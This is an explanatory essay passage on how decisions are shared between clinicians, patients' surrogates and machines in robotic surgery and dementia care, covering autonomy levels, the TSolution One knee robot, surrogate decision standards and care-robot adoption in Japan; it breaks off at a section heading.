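# Shared human and machine decisions in surgery and in the care of incapacitated people: whether they are inevitable, and where human authority must remain

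## Who decides when a machine helps in surgery or care

In hybrid medical decision-making, a person and a machine each decide part of what a medical team or carer does to or for a patient. Surgeons operate through robotic arms and leave some steps entirely to the machine. People who cannot move their own arms steer robotic ones. Nurses and relatives use sensors to watch over people with dementia, and researchers have proposed programs to predict what an unconscious patient would want. These arrangements differ in how much the machine decides and in whose decision it was originally.

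In a knee replacement with TSolution One, a robot that dates back to 1992 under its old name, Robodoc, the machine mills bone to a plan the surgeon has approved. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. Before the operation, the surgeon loads a CT scan of the leg into a planning workstation, picks an implant and fits a virtual copy of it to a 3D model of the bones, which takes fifteen to twenty minutes. In theatre, the surgeon opens the knee, pins the thigh bone and shin bone rigidly to the robot, and marks landmarks on the bone so that the software can line up the plan with the real leg. The surgeon then starts the robot, which makes all the cuts. The surgeon keeps an override button throughout, because the robot cannot tell one kind of tissue from another. Someone has to hold the soft tissue out of the cutter's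 path or stop the machine.

In an invented case, a man of eighty-four with advanced dementia has pneumonia for the third time in a year and can no longer follow a conversation about treatment. His doctor thinks a hospital stay might extend his life by some months but would cause him a good deal of fear and confusion, and offers comfort care in the nursing home instead. His daughter has to decide. The doctor shows her a computer program's estimate that there is an 80 per cent chance her father would have refused to go to hospital.

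In both cases, "the decision" is really several decisions, and a machine can make one of them and have no part in the next. Asking whether the person or the machine decided is therefore unhelpful. Somebody recommended a new knee, and the patient agreed to it. Somebody chose the implant, its angle and when to start cutting, and somebody had to keep deciding to let the milling continue. At the nursing home, somebody decided that there were two options, that the daughter was the right person to ask, and that the program's estimate should be part of the conversation. The daughter then has to decide how much the 80 per cent should count, and only after that whether her father goes to hospital.

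### Four functions

Engineers have a tool for taking the bundle apart. It comes from IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body for electrical devices, prepared jointly with robotics experts from the International Organization for Standardization. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) is guidance for manufacturers with no binding force, and a bone-reshaping robot is one of its worked examples. It separates four functions:

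- **Generate:** come up with one or more options for what to do.
- **Select:** settle on one of them.
- **Execute:** carry it out.
- **Monitor:** keep track of the patient, the surroundings and the progress of the work.

A person, a machine, or both together can perform each function. The IEC wrote the scheme for equipment that acts on patients, so applying it to a prediction program goes slightly beyond its original purpose, but is still instructive.

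| Function | Knee replacement | Father with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon, working with the planning software | Doctor proposes the treatments; program produces a prediction about them |
| Select | Surgeon | Daughter |
| Execute | Robot cuts the bone; surgeon does the rest | Doctors and nurses |
| Monitor | Robot checks that the knee is within its working range; surgeon watches the soft tissue | Doctors, nurses and daughter |

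Some of these entries are open to dispute. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, credit TSolution One itself with generating a plan for each patient. The description on file at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States, gives the robot a smaller role: the scans assist the physician with planning, and the robotic tool carries out the plan "under the direction of the surgeon". In the account by Liow and colleagues, the most detailed of the three, the surgeon chooses the implant and fits it. "Surgeon, working with the software" therefore seems the safest reading. In their account, the surgeon also shares the human part of the operation with an employee of the manufacturer, whom the table leaves out. The employee has to be in the room to control the robot, give technical help and sort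 out errors about the knee's position.

The dementia column may understate the machine's influence. The program selects nothing, but the daughter sees its answer before she gives her own, and none of the four functions captures this. A formula from computer science comes closer. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of combining people with machine-learning models and treats human oversight as the simplest. The machine produces an answer, and the person accepts or rejects it. The paper writes the person's choice as a function *ρ*(*x*, *y*, *z*, *f*), where *x* is the information about the case, *y* is the machine's prediction, *z* is the person's own expertise, and *f* is the machine's rule for getting from *x* to *y*. The paper notes that in many cases *f* drops out, because the person has no access to the machine's workings or does not take them into account.

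The daughter is in that position. She has plenty of *z*, having known her father all her life, but without *f* she cannot tell whether the 80 per cent is based on anything he ever said or only on what other men of his age tend to want. The surgeon is better off, because even a surgeon who has never seen the planning software's code can rotate the 3D plan on the screen and compare it with the scan.

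Punzi and colleagues distinguish oversight from two closer forms of collaboration between person and machine. In the first, a separate program assigns each case to either the person or the machine, which then decides alone. In the second, the person and the machine correct each other's reasoning over several rounds. Planning knee surgery involves a little of this back-and-forth, though the planning software does not learn from the surgeon in the way Punzi and colleagues envisage.

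The functions also nest inside one another. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) sketches an assistant for operations that surgeons perform through a thin camera tube. The surgeon tells it to pull a flap of tissue taut with the forceps, and the model works out where each instrument should go. The surgeon selects the task, but the machine still does a lot of selecting, because it may choose among small movements within limits that somebody approved in advance.

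It also matters when the surgeon can change the plan. When Liow and colleagues wrote, a surgeon whose TSolution One plan stopped fitting the situation mid-operation had to abandon the robot and finish conventionally. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, followed sixty knee replacements with a newer milling robot, CUVIS-Joint. This robot still does the cutting, but the surgeon can revise its plan during the operation after testing the soft tissues.

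### Levels and loops

Much of the literature compresses all this into one grade, the level of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5 and rates how much a medical robot decides and does without a person. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the levels are:

- **Level 0, no autonomy:** the surgeon does everything, and there is no robot.
- **Level 1, robot assistance:** the surgeon controls every movement, and the robot copies, steadies or constrains it.
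- **Level 2, task autonomy:** the robot carries out a preprogrammed action that the surgeon has chosen and set up.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** the robot proposes plans for the particular patient, the surgeon picks or revises one, and the robot carries it out.
- **Level 4, high-level autonomy:** the robot picks the best plan itself and, once the surgeon approves, can finish without help.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** the robot plans and performs the whole procedure with no prior approval.

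These grades are not firm. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put the same kind of bone milling at level 4 because the machine, not the hand, removes the tissue. Even level 3 seems high by Lee and colleagues' own definition, under which the robot constantly monitors its surroundings and updates its strategy. The machine that Liow and colleagues describe keeps to its plan and cannot recognise a ligament.

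The lowest levels are also defined inconsistently. Most surgical robots on the market are teleoperated, meaning they copy the surgeon's movements and decide nothing themselves. Lee and colleagues count that as level 1 because they keep level 0 for surgery without a robot. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi, 2021) puts most commercial platforms at level 0. Readers need to know which scale a writer is using to understand what "level 3" means.

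A second set of terms describes the human's role while the machine works. A person *in the loop* approves each action. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene. A person *out of the loop* does neither. The knee surgeon is in the loop during planning and on the loop during milling, so one operation can include both roles. The daughter is in the loop because nothing happens to her father until she answers. Gumbs and colleagues illustrate the out-of-the-loop case with the cardiac pacemaker, which senses the heartbeat and acts on it for years with no clinician involved.

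Gumbs and colleagues define level 5 as "out of the loop", but on Lee and colleagues' scale a surgeon may supervise at any level and can step in even when the robot is fully autonomous. The level then describes what the machine can do alone, while the loop position describes what a person is actually doing. Being on the loop is also a fairly weak condition, because a surgeon who is ready to intervene may still lack what philosophers and lawyers call meaningful human control. That requires the machine to respond to the relevant human reasons and its acts to trace back to a person who understood it.

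Neither vocabulary establishes who holds authority, meaning who is entitled to say yes, no or stop. The IEC defines the degree of autonomy by the "properties and capabilities" of the equipment, as quoted in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022), whereas authority comes from consent, from law, and from the conditions under which a regulator lets a hospital use the device. At present those conditions make the surgeon the final decision-maker for robots at levels 2 and 3, as Lee and colleagues point out. A regulator could change that rule without any change to the robot.

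Machines with the same grade can differ in whether the patient is able to stop the procedure. Two of the level 3 machines in their review are one that mills bone and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. A hair-transplant patient is usually awake under local anaesthetic and can call a halt at any moment, but the woman having her knee replaced can't do so if she is under general anaesthetic.

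Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, count patients among the collaborators because their consent, their preferences and what they can tolerate determine whether a robot should do something it is able to do. They also want it to be explicit who started a task, who approved any escalation, who stepped in when things went wrong and who remained accountable. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgeon-controlled robotic operating, has a similar list for each automated function, including who may override it and who answers for it, and none of these entries can be inferred from a robot's autonomy level on the 0 to 5 scale.

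### Three patients

The patient is often the more important "human in the loop", although discussions of the term tend to assume that the human is a clinician. The word "incapacitated" makes the patient's role unclear, because people apply it to patients in very different positions.

A patient under general anaesthetic cannot make decisions, but she gave her consent while she could, and it still governs what happens to her. The surgeon acts within her authority. Problems arise when events go beyond what she agreed to. If a surgical robot fails and the surgeon has to finish by hand, it matters whether anyone told her beforehand that this might happen.

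A man paralysed from the neck down who eats with the help of a robotic arm is in nearly the opposite position. He cannot carry out the movement, but he can decide what he wants, and he can change his mind with the spoon halfway to his mouth. He is physically disabled, and calling him incapacitated invites people to treat him as if he could not decide. The authority is his, and he exercises it from moment to moment. The danger is that a machine's prediction or a helper's guess about what he wants will replace asking him.

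The father with dementia lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it is needed. The term "incapacitated person" is best kept for people like him. Because capacity applies to one decision at one time, he may lack it for the choice about hospital but still have it for what he eats at lunch or whether the nurse may wash him now. He keeps the authority to make any decision for which he has capacity.

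If he does not, a surrogate decides for him. This may be someone he appointed, someone the law designates, or his next of kin. His daughter has this authority, but she holds it on his behalf, so her own preference about where he should spend his last months is not supposed to settle the matter.

Two standards guide surrogates' decisions. Substituted judgement means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while best interests means choosing what would be best for the patient, taking the patient's known wishes into account. They often lead to the same decision, but not always. Suppose the father used to say that he would never want treatment to prolong a life with dementia, and now spends his afternoons contentedly in the garden. Substituted judgement would probably favour refusing hospital care. The best interests standard may not, because his present contentment also counts.

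Under substituted judgement, the program's figure of 80 per cent is an attempt to answer the daughter's question. Under best interests, it is at most evidence of the patient's wishes, to weigh along with his prognosis and how distressing the hospital stay would be. The daughter therefore needs to know which standard applies before she can decide how much weight to give the figure, and she cannot learn that from the program.

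## The argument that shared decisions are inevitable

Shared decisions are inevitable in the weak sense that they already happen. A knee surgeon who approves a plan and then lets a robot mill the bone is sharing decisions with a machine. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in the FDA's records up to December 2023, and graded seven of them as able to plan or carry out part of a procedure themselves. These few machines do not establish the stronger, disputed claim that such arrangements will spread through surgery and care, and that they will last.

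Writers also mean different things by "inevitable". Some predict that machines will take a share of these decisions whether or not anyone likes it. Others mean that this is a practical necessity, because there are too few surgeons and carers for hospitals and care homes to look after everyone without machines that settle some things alone. Others mean that it is morally required, because it would be wrong to keep such machines from patients who would be better off with them. Lee and colleagues are making a prediction. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* (Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the argument from necessity, saying that closing the gap in access to surgery will require tools that stretch existing expertise further. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) gives an example with moral force: feeding robots could let disabled people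 eat in more privacy, but a belief that robots dehumanise care might stop anyone from developing them.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A forecast that decisions will be shared can be correct even if the change is regrettable, and hospitals may need shared decisions for decades without adopting them. A moral requirement only makes sense if people could do otherwise, so anyone who argues that hospitals ought to share decisions with machines concedes that hospitals might not do so.

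The case for the strong claim has four premises, though writers tend to state one or two and assume the rest:

1. **Shortage:** the need for surgery and care is outgrowing the supply of people to provide them.
2. **Capability:** machines can safely make some of the decisions involved.
3. **Adoption:** where there is both a shortage and a capable machine, hospitals and care homes will adopt the machine.
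4. **Human remainder:** machines will not take over every decision, because competence, law or legitimacy requires a person for some of them.

The premises about shortage, capability and adoption, if true, would together show that shared decisions will spread. The argument also needs the premise that some decisions will remain with humans, because otherwise sharing might only be a stage before machines decide everything. The capability premise is fairly safe to accept for narrow tasks such as cutting bone to an approved plan, but much less so for soft tissue, where the evidence is still mostly experimental. The other three premises are more open to dispute than they look.

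### How large the shortage is

*Surgical health policy 2025–35* (Nepogodiev, Picciochi and colleagues, 2025), a ten-year follow-up to a *Lancet* commission on access to surgery, estimates that at least 160 million needed operations a year do not happen, up from an earlier estimate of 143 million. The number of operations performed worldwide rose from 234 million in 2008 to 266 million in 2019, but need rose faster. The world is also short of more than a million surgeons and anaesthetists. None of the low- and middle-income countries with data is on course to meet the commission's 2030 target for the number of operations.

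The figure of 160 million is based on a benchmark of 5,000 operations a year per 100,000 people, not on a count of patients on waiting lists. It measures how much surgery populations should be getting, but whether hospitals buy machines depends on how much someone is ready to pay for.

The location of the gap is also a problem for the argument, because the hospitals best placed to buy a robot are mostly the ones that already have surgeons. Small first-referral hospitals, where patients in poor countries would most easily reach surgery, have a median of one surgeon, compared with twenty in large specialist hospitals. Nine in ten hospitals in low-income countries have power cuts. The bone-milling robot TSolution One cannot start without a CT scan, and a CT scanner in every hospital that performs emergency abdominal surgery is one of the goals Nepogodiev and colleagues set for 2035. Seifi and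 colleagues call AI and robotics "potential equalizers in global surgical access", but when Nepogodiev and colleagues discuss technology, they list telemedicine, wearable sensors, software that reads X-rays, and electronic records, and do not include surgical robots.

Long-term care suits the argument better, because a country short of care workers can also be wealthy. In Japan, people aged 65 and over made up 29.3 per cent of the population in 2024. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites projections that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Officials had once forecast a shortage of 380,000 for 2025. Care has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese economy overall. South Korea also expects a substantial shortage of care workers by 2028.

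Even here, the shortage of care workers is partly a result of low pay. In 2017 Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, 7 per cent more than the average minimum wage of 902. The government fixes what nursing homes can charge for publicly insured care, so a home that wants to pay much more has to find the money elsewhere in its budget. Nobody can control the ageing of the population, at least for the next few decades, but care workers' pay can be changed.

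### What Japanese care homes did with robots

Japan is probably the fairest test of the adoption premise, since it has the shortage, a robot industry and a government that wants robots to ease the shortage. From 2013 two ministries paid companies to develop care robots for chosen tasks, such as moving residents from bed to wheelchair. From 2015 some prefectures (regional governments) also subsidised purchases, typically covering half the price up to 100,000 yen (about 1,000 US dollars) per robot. If a shortage and a capable machine lead to adoption, Japan should adopt care robots before other countries do.

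The anthropologist James Wright spent more than eighteen months on fieldwork in Japan, including seven in a nursing home that tried out three robots. In MIT Technology Review (2023), he describes Hug, a lifting robot meant to spare staff from lifting residents by hand; Paro, a furry robotic seal meant to provide a form of animal therapy and to distract residents with dementia who kept calling for staff; and Pepper, a humanoid robot used in recreation sessions. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, Wright calls the home's attempts to introduce them failures. In his book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, he reports that the robots created work, because somebody had to look after them and residents got little out of them unless a member of staff joined in. The manager concluded that none of the three had saved enough labour. Wright also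 reports some evidence that other homes use their robots for a short time and then lock them in a cupboard.

Eggleston and colleagues come to a more optimistic conclusion from 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26 per cent had adopted at least one robot, up from 17.6 per cent a year earlier. The most common kind, in 14.9 per cent of homes, was a monitoring robot that alerts staff when a resident has got out of bed, fallen or needs help. Only 2.8 per cent had a communication robot.

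Homes that buy robots tend to be larger and better managed, so simply comparing their staffing with that of other homes would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues instead used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, which seems to have had little to do with its local labour market. That number affected how many homes bought robots but should not have affected their staffing in any other way, so differences in staffing that track it are more likely to be an effect of the robots. By this estimate, adopting robots led to about 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses, and made managers about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

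These effects are large, but they should be treated with caution. The plain comparison shows only about 4 per cent more care workers and 7 per cent more nurses. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that this is because homes with hiring problems are more likely to adopt robots, which is plausible but hard to check. All the increase was in part-time and temporary staff, and the survey did not record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would count as having grown. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a 2025 companion paper by some of the same researchers, uses data from 2020 to 2022 and also links robots to higher employment and better retention and care quality, but those results are correlations.

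Wright's observations and the survey conflict less than they seem to. Wright observed a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid robot, while the survey is mostly about sensors. The survey also recorded whether a home had adopted a robot, not how often anyone used it, so an unused robot might still count. Neither found robots replacing staff.

Eggleston and colleagues' paper complicates the view that shortage drives adoption. Planned subsidies strongly predicted which homes had robots, but the researchers found no link between the subsidies and local ageing, unemployment or difficulty in hiring. The shortage existed throughout Japan, and robots went where a prefecture had decided to pay for them. A defender of the premise can reply that 43 of the 47 prefectures were offering subsidies by 2019, so prefectures that had held out came round within a few years. That reply seems fair, and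 it suggests a more modest premise, that institutions facing a shortage adopt machines when somebody else shares the cost and the machine fits the work. This is still a forecast, but it depends on conditions that governments and manufacturers can fail to meet.

The monitoring robots also show how a machine can take over a decision without anyone announcing it. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32 per cent of workers who had used the robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. A night carer used to decide when to check on each resident. Now, for some residents on some nights, she checks only when the sensor alerts her.

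### Surgery and its neighbours

Lee and colleagues end their review by calling increasing robotic autonomy "seemingly inevitable given progress in adjacent fields". Those fields are industrial and assistive robotics, where robots already work around people with considerable independence. Earlier in the paper, they refer more cautiously to a "perceived inevitability".

The comparison with factories works well for bone. A factory robot repeats the same task on rigid parts in known positions, and a knee that a surgeon has scanned and pinned to a robot is about as close to that as a living body gets. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, reports that surgeons, engineers and funders at a meeting in Indianapolis expected autonomy to arrive first in such procedures: joint replacement, spinal implants, biopsies, catheter procedures and scan-guided brain surgery. The comparison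 mostly fails for tissue that stretches and bleeds. Similarly, Eggleston and colleagues expect automation in services to lag behind manufacturing because fewer service tasks are suited to it.

Factories also differ from hospitals in who has to agree to a new robot. A manufacturer can install a welding robot because it saves money. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch think efficiency alone does not establish a need for a healthcare robot, because the effects on society count too. In the United States, a new surgical robot needs clearance from the FDA, which has so far classed them all as moderate-risk. Lee and colleagues note speculation that robots at level 4 or 5 would be classed as high-risk, which would make approval much slower and more expensive. Some people also worry that such a machine would be practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

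As for assistive robots, some of the best field evidence is Wright's, and in his nursing home the robots failed.

Lee and colleagues' own data give the analogy only moderate support. Of the three level 3 robots in their data, two first reached the US market in 2011 and one in 2015, and no others followed in the next eight years. Of the 34 new robots the FDA cleared from 2015 on, 30 were at level 1. There was some growth at level 2, with two new robots in 2017 and another in 2023. Regulatory clearance lags behind laboratory work, so these counts may understate what robots can do. But the claim of inevitability is about what hospitals will use, and on that measure there was a trend towards autonomy, though it was slow.

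### Choice, money and refusal

The usual philosophical objection to such arguments is that they rest on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Critics say that calling an outcome "inevitable" hides the decisions of particular people. For example, officials in Tokyo chose which care tasks to fund, and ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, chose to start a programme to develop autonomous surgical robots. People who call the outcome inevitable sometimes also have a stake in it. The meeting that Wachs describes was partly meant to launch a new centre for medical robotics, with Wachs as its first director.

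A defender of the forecast can accept all of this and still expect many separate officials, facing the same ageing population and the same budget, to make the same choice, as forty-three prefectures more or less did. That expectation doesn't depend on believing that technology advances by itself. But the defender can't treat the pressures on those officials as fixed. Robots are attractive partly because care wages are close to the legal minimum, and those wages are the result of policy.

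The most practical objection is that governments could train and pay more people. Nepogodiev and colleagues describe a partnership between Irish and African surgical colleges that has graduated 910 surgeons across 14 countries since 2007. They also recommend task shifting, in which other health workers take over some of a surgeon's work. Task shifting appears safe for selected patients having caesareans, hernia repairs or anaesthesia, though they want more evidence on its limits.

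Supporters of new devices reply that this is far too slow. *Closing the global surgical divide*, a 2026 article proposing histotripsy (destroying diseased tissue with focused ultrasound instead of a knife), argues that surgical teams need ten to fifteen years of training after medical school and that an operating theatre costs 2 to 5 million dollars. On that view, poor countries would need generations to catch up even with unlimited funding. It is true that 910 surgeons in eighteen years is a tiny fraction of a shortfall of more than a million. But this is a weaker argument for surgical robots than it seems. Nepogodiev and colleagues put surgical training programmes at four years or more, though independent practice often takes longer, and task shifting avoids much of that wait. More importantly, histotripsy is at least meant to avoid cutting, whereas a surgical robot would replace only the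 surgeon's hands. It would still need the theatre, the power, the sterile instruments and somebody to give the anaesthetic, so most of the cost would remain.

Care homes may not have to choose between people and machines. Among the Japanese homes with robots, 59 per cent said they were raising wages to keep staff, compared with 45 per cent of the homes without. Better pay can draw workers from other jobs, but it cannot enlarge a shrinking working-age population, and many of the foreign nurses who qualified in Japan between 2008 and 2019 later left. A country in that position will probably want both higher wages and robots. This fits the forecast reasonably well, but it fits the claim of necessity less well because nobody knows how much of the staffing gap better pay would close.

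Cost may be a stronger objection. Participants in the Indianapolis meeting listed high implementation costs among the barriers to AI in surgery, and in 2017 nearly three-quarters of the surveyed Japanese homes were in prefectures that offered subsidies. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch expected in 2021 that cheaper and more capable robots would lead to deployment "at an unprecedented rate". Purchase prices may well fall, but robots also need maintenance, staff have to step in between robot and resident, and surgeons using TSolution One have needed an employee of the manufacturer in the room. These additional costs are largely wages, which the robots were supposed to save.

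Finally, patients may refuse. Wachs reports a worry that people forgive human error under stress but expect near-perfection from robots, so one visible failure could lead them to reject a machine with a better record than surgeons. In care, Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff were fairly open to robots for lifting and indirect tasks, but much more worried about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people. Relatives and other unpaid carers in Hungary made a similar distinction. A defender would say that people's attitudes to unfamiliar machines don't reliably predict what they will accept once the machines are familiar, and that patients will be less selective if the alternative is no operation. Both points have some force, but patients' acceptance of a machine when they have no real alternative is a poor reason to call the arrangement acceptable.

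Some patients are also less able to refuse than others. A woman who is offered a robotic knee replacement can ask for a surgeon to operate without the robot, and hospitals will notice if enough patients do. A man with advanced dementia may not understand that there is a sensor in his room, so he may be unable to object to it. His daughter or the care home's manager decides for him, and a manager who is short of night staff has a reason to accept the sensor. If resistance from patients slows the spread of machines, it will slow it least among people who lack decision-making capacity.

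### Whether sharing would last

Even if the machines do spread, the argument still depends on the premise that humans will keep some part in the decisions. If they don't, sharing will be only a stage on the way to full automation.

Wachs's report is the clearest recent statement that surgical decisions will stay shared, at least for a while. It forecasts that "complex adaptive surgery" will stay human-led "for the foreseeable future". It describes shared control, in which the robot carries out limited subtasks and the surgeon supervises, as the most realistic near-term model, and predicts that robots will not replace surgeons in the long run either. Its reasons mostly concern competence: soft tissue is unpredictable, good data are scarce, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a machine is fit to operate.

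Those reasons could stop applying. The same report sorts surgical tasks into short-term and long-term candidates for autonomy, and the long-term list includes dissecting soft tissue, controlling bleeding and adapting decisions during the operation. These tasks are a good part of what "human-led" currently means. The report doesn't put a date on "foreseeable", and its forecast came from one-day discussions, so it is best read as informed opinion about the coming years.

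Lee and colleagues leave room for an outcome other than shared decisions. They found no robots at level 4 or 5, but they want regulators to prepare for them, and they doubt that keeping the surgeon as the final decision-maker will be sufficient for more autonomous machines. They don't predict that surgeons will stop watching. But if a robot could plan and finish an operation reliably, a hospital would reasonably ask why a surgeon needed to watch, and the answer would depend on whether the surgeon and robot together did better than the robot alone. The pacemaker is already a small precedent for a machine that acts without a clinician watching.

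The shortage of surgeons and carers gives hospitals a reason to want machines, but a machine relieves the shortage only if supervising it takes less staff time than the work it replaces. A surgeon who stands beside a milling robot with a hand near the override button is still occupied with one patient, even if the robot cuts more accurately. Participants in the Indianapolis meeting followed this logic when they discussed battlefields and disasters, where they imagined one remote expert giving general instructions to several robots that would handle the details. The monitoring robots in Japanese nursing homes likewise save visits to the extent that carers trust the sensor instead of going to look.

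Scarcity is a reason to keep shrinking the human role, so the more the argument relies on scarcity, the harder it is to claim that sharing will last. Law can protect that role for a time, but legislators and regulators can change the law, and the same shortages will put them under pressure to do so. Competence justifies a human role only while people are better than machines at something that matters. Legitimacy, the idea that some decisions belong to the patient or to a person who answers to the patient, is the only one of these three grounds for keeping people involved that a better machine would not by itself weaken.

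## What machines already decide in operating rooms

Most surgical robots on the American market make no decisions, and the few that make them do so within narrow limits. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA records and found 49 surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They graded 42 at level 1 autonomy, where the surgeon controls every movement. Four were at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5.

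The count stops in December 2023, but reviews published in 2026, such as *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still rely on it. The count also covers products rather than operations, so a robot used in a handful of clinics has the same weight as da Vinci, the teleoperated system that dominates the market. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Coste, Barbot and Chevalier) cites the manufacturer's figures of more than 6,000 da Vinci units sold and more than seven million operations. Therefore, the share of operations in which a robot carries out a step by itself is probably well below seven in 49.

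Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data. All three robots at level 3 had it, as did three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. One reason is that 44 of the 49 reached the market by a regulatory route that requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers usually show this through tests that involve no patients.

A robot can also be fairly autonomous without using AI. Of the seven robots at levels 2 and 3, only Senhance, a level 2 system for keyhole surgery, had machine learning in its FDA submission. The maker of ARTAS, a level 3 hair-transplant robot, advertises AI but did not mention it in its FDA summary. TSolution One, also at level 3, follows a plan and does not use machine learning.

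### From scan to finished cut

In a knee replacement with TSolution One, the surgeon plans the cuts on a CT scan and the robot mills them, which leaves the robot little to decide. The surgeon plans for a straight line from hip through knee to ankle. Once the surgeon is satisfied with the plan, the team loads it onto the robot, where a fixed control file guides the arm. These details come from the account by Liow and colleagues and from the manufacturer's summary for the FDA, republished in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019).

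In theatre, the surgeon touches a probe to a series of points on the bone, and the software calculates the position of the scanned bone that fits them. This step, called registration, matches the plan to the patient's body. If the bone shifts during milling, the team can use two markers fixed in it to recover the registration. The surgeon has a stop button that stays down once pressed. After milling, the surgeon balances the ligaments, tests the fit and cements the implant in place.

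The surgeon makes and approves the plan before the cutter touches bone, so almost the only decision left is whether to stop, and that is mostly up to the surgeon.

Registration matters because the robot cuts where the software has placed the bone. If the surgeon records the points badly, the robot can make a precise cut in the wrong place. In *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues (2021) had three surgeons use TSolution One on ten artificial knees each. One had practiced independently for more than fifteen years, one for about five, and one did not yet replace knees independently. No cut was off by as much as 3 mm or 3 degrees, but the errors were consistently in the same directions, with the thigh bone cut typically 1.6 mm too high and the shin bone cut 1.4 mm too far back.

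The differences between the surgeons were all under a millimetre. Where they were statistically significant, the most experienced surgeon's cuts were slightly further from the plan. Cosendey and colleagues think the differences probably came from how each surgeon recorded the registration points. A trainee using this robot can apparently cut about as accurately as a senior colleague, at least on artificial bone with no ligaments, cartilage or deformity.

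Results in patients were more mixed. *Safe and effective use of active robotics for TKA* (Stulberg, Zadzilka and colleagues, 2021) reported a 115-patient trial that the manufacturer also submitted to the FDA. Three months after surgery, 15 of the 115 legs (13 per cent) were out of line with the plan by the trial's 3-degree standard. The manufacturer compared this with 32 per cent in a review of 1,376 conventional operations. No patient had any of the seven complications the researchers had listed in advance, whereas published rates would predict about nine cases.

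The comparison is fairly weak because the trial had no control group. Other surgeons did the conventional operations at other times, and the 32 per cent figure measures deviation from a straight leg, not from each patient's own plan. Stulberg was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer and held its stock or stock options, according to the disclosures in Stulberg and Zadzilka's *Active robotic technologies for total knee arthroplasty* (2021).

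Liow and colleagues compared robotic and conventional surgery at their own hospital. No patient in the robotic group had a leg more than 3 degrees out of line, against 19.4 per cent of the conventional group. After two years, the robotic group scored higher on some measures of quality of life, but the difference in knee function was not statistically significant.

Their surgeons also abandoned the robot in 10 per cent of cases, and other surgeons have reported figures as high as 22 per cent. In 3.2 per cent of their patients, technical errors after an abandoned robotic procedure led to early repeat surgery. A hospital with this robot therefore needs a surgeon who can replace a knee without it. Good data on such problems are scarce. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, a systematic review covering several robots, included only 21 studies, four of them randomised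 trials, and excluded others mostly because they had no data on complications.

Newer milling robots may be easier to work with. Park and colleagues found that surgeons needed 39 operations with CUVIS-Joint to complete the learning curve for operating time, but placed implants accurately from the start, even as trainees rotated through the team.

The manufacturer of TSolution One has since brought out a less autonomous knee robot, TMINI, a handheld tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. Lee and colleagues grade it at level 2. Innolitics lists an FDA clearance for an updated version in July 2024 and another TMINI clearance in March 2026. In *A novel handheld wireless robot for total knee arthroplasty*, Sah, Womack and colleagues report early results similar to those of manual surgery, but they followed patients for only three months, and all five authors work for the manufacturer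 or receive money from it.

### Hair follicles and prostate tissue

Unlike TSolution One, which carries out one large plan, ARTAS makes a long series of small choices. Its manufacturer says the software tracks each hair follicle, lines up the harvesting tool at the best angle and adjusts when the patient moves. If that description is right, ARTAS fits the definition of level 3 better than the knee robot does, because it updates its actions as it works. Each choice also carries little risk, since the patient will usually lose only one follicle if it is wrong.

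The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon views the prostate through a camera and on ultrasound, and maps the part to remove. According to *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025), the surgeon sets the angle and depth of the jet and the contours of the cut. The robot then moves the jet under the surgeon's supervision and cannot go outside those limits. As with the knee, the surgeon generates and selects the plan, and the machine executes it.

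These machines work on different tissue but depend on similar conditions. Somebody settles the plan, or at least the rules for making it, before the robot removes anything. The robot works in a bounded region, and the tissue keeps still or moves in ways the robot can track. Bone is rigid and the team can clamp it, the scalp lies flat over the skull, and the prostate, though soft, is fairly well anchored in the pelvis. The third level 3 robot, Mona Lisa, meets the same conditions. It proposes a plan for sampling the prostate, lets the doctor change it, and then positions a guide for the needle.

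Under these conditions, the surgeon can make most of the judgements in advance. A surgeon can spend twenty minutes planning a knee operation, and then change the plan, before surgery begins. Few operations allow this. Khanna and colleagues point out that most of the more autonomous robots operate on hard tissue, in procedures that involve simpler handling than keyhole surgery on soft organs.

### Why the same task can be level 2, 3 or 4

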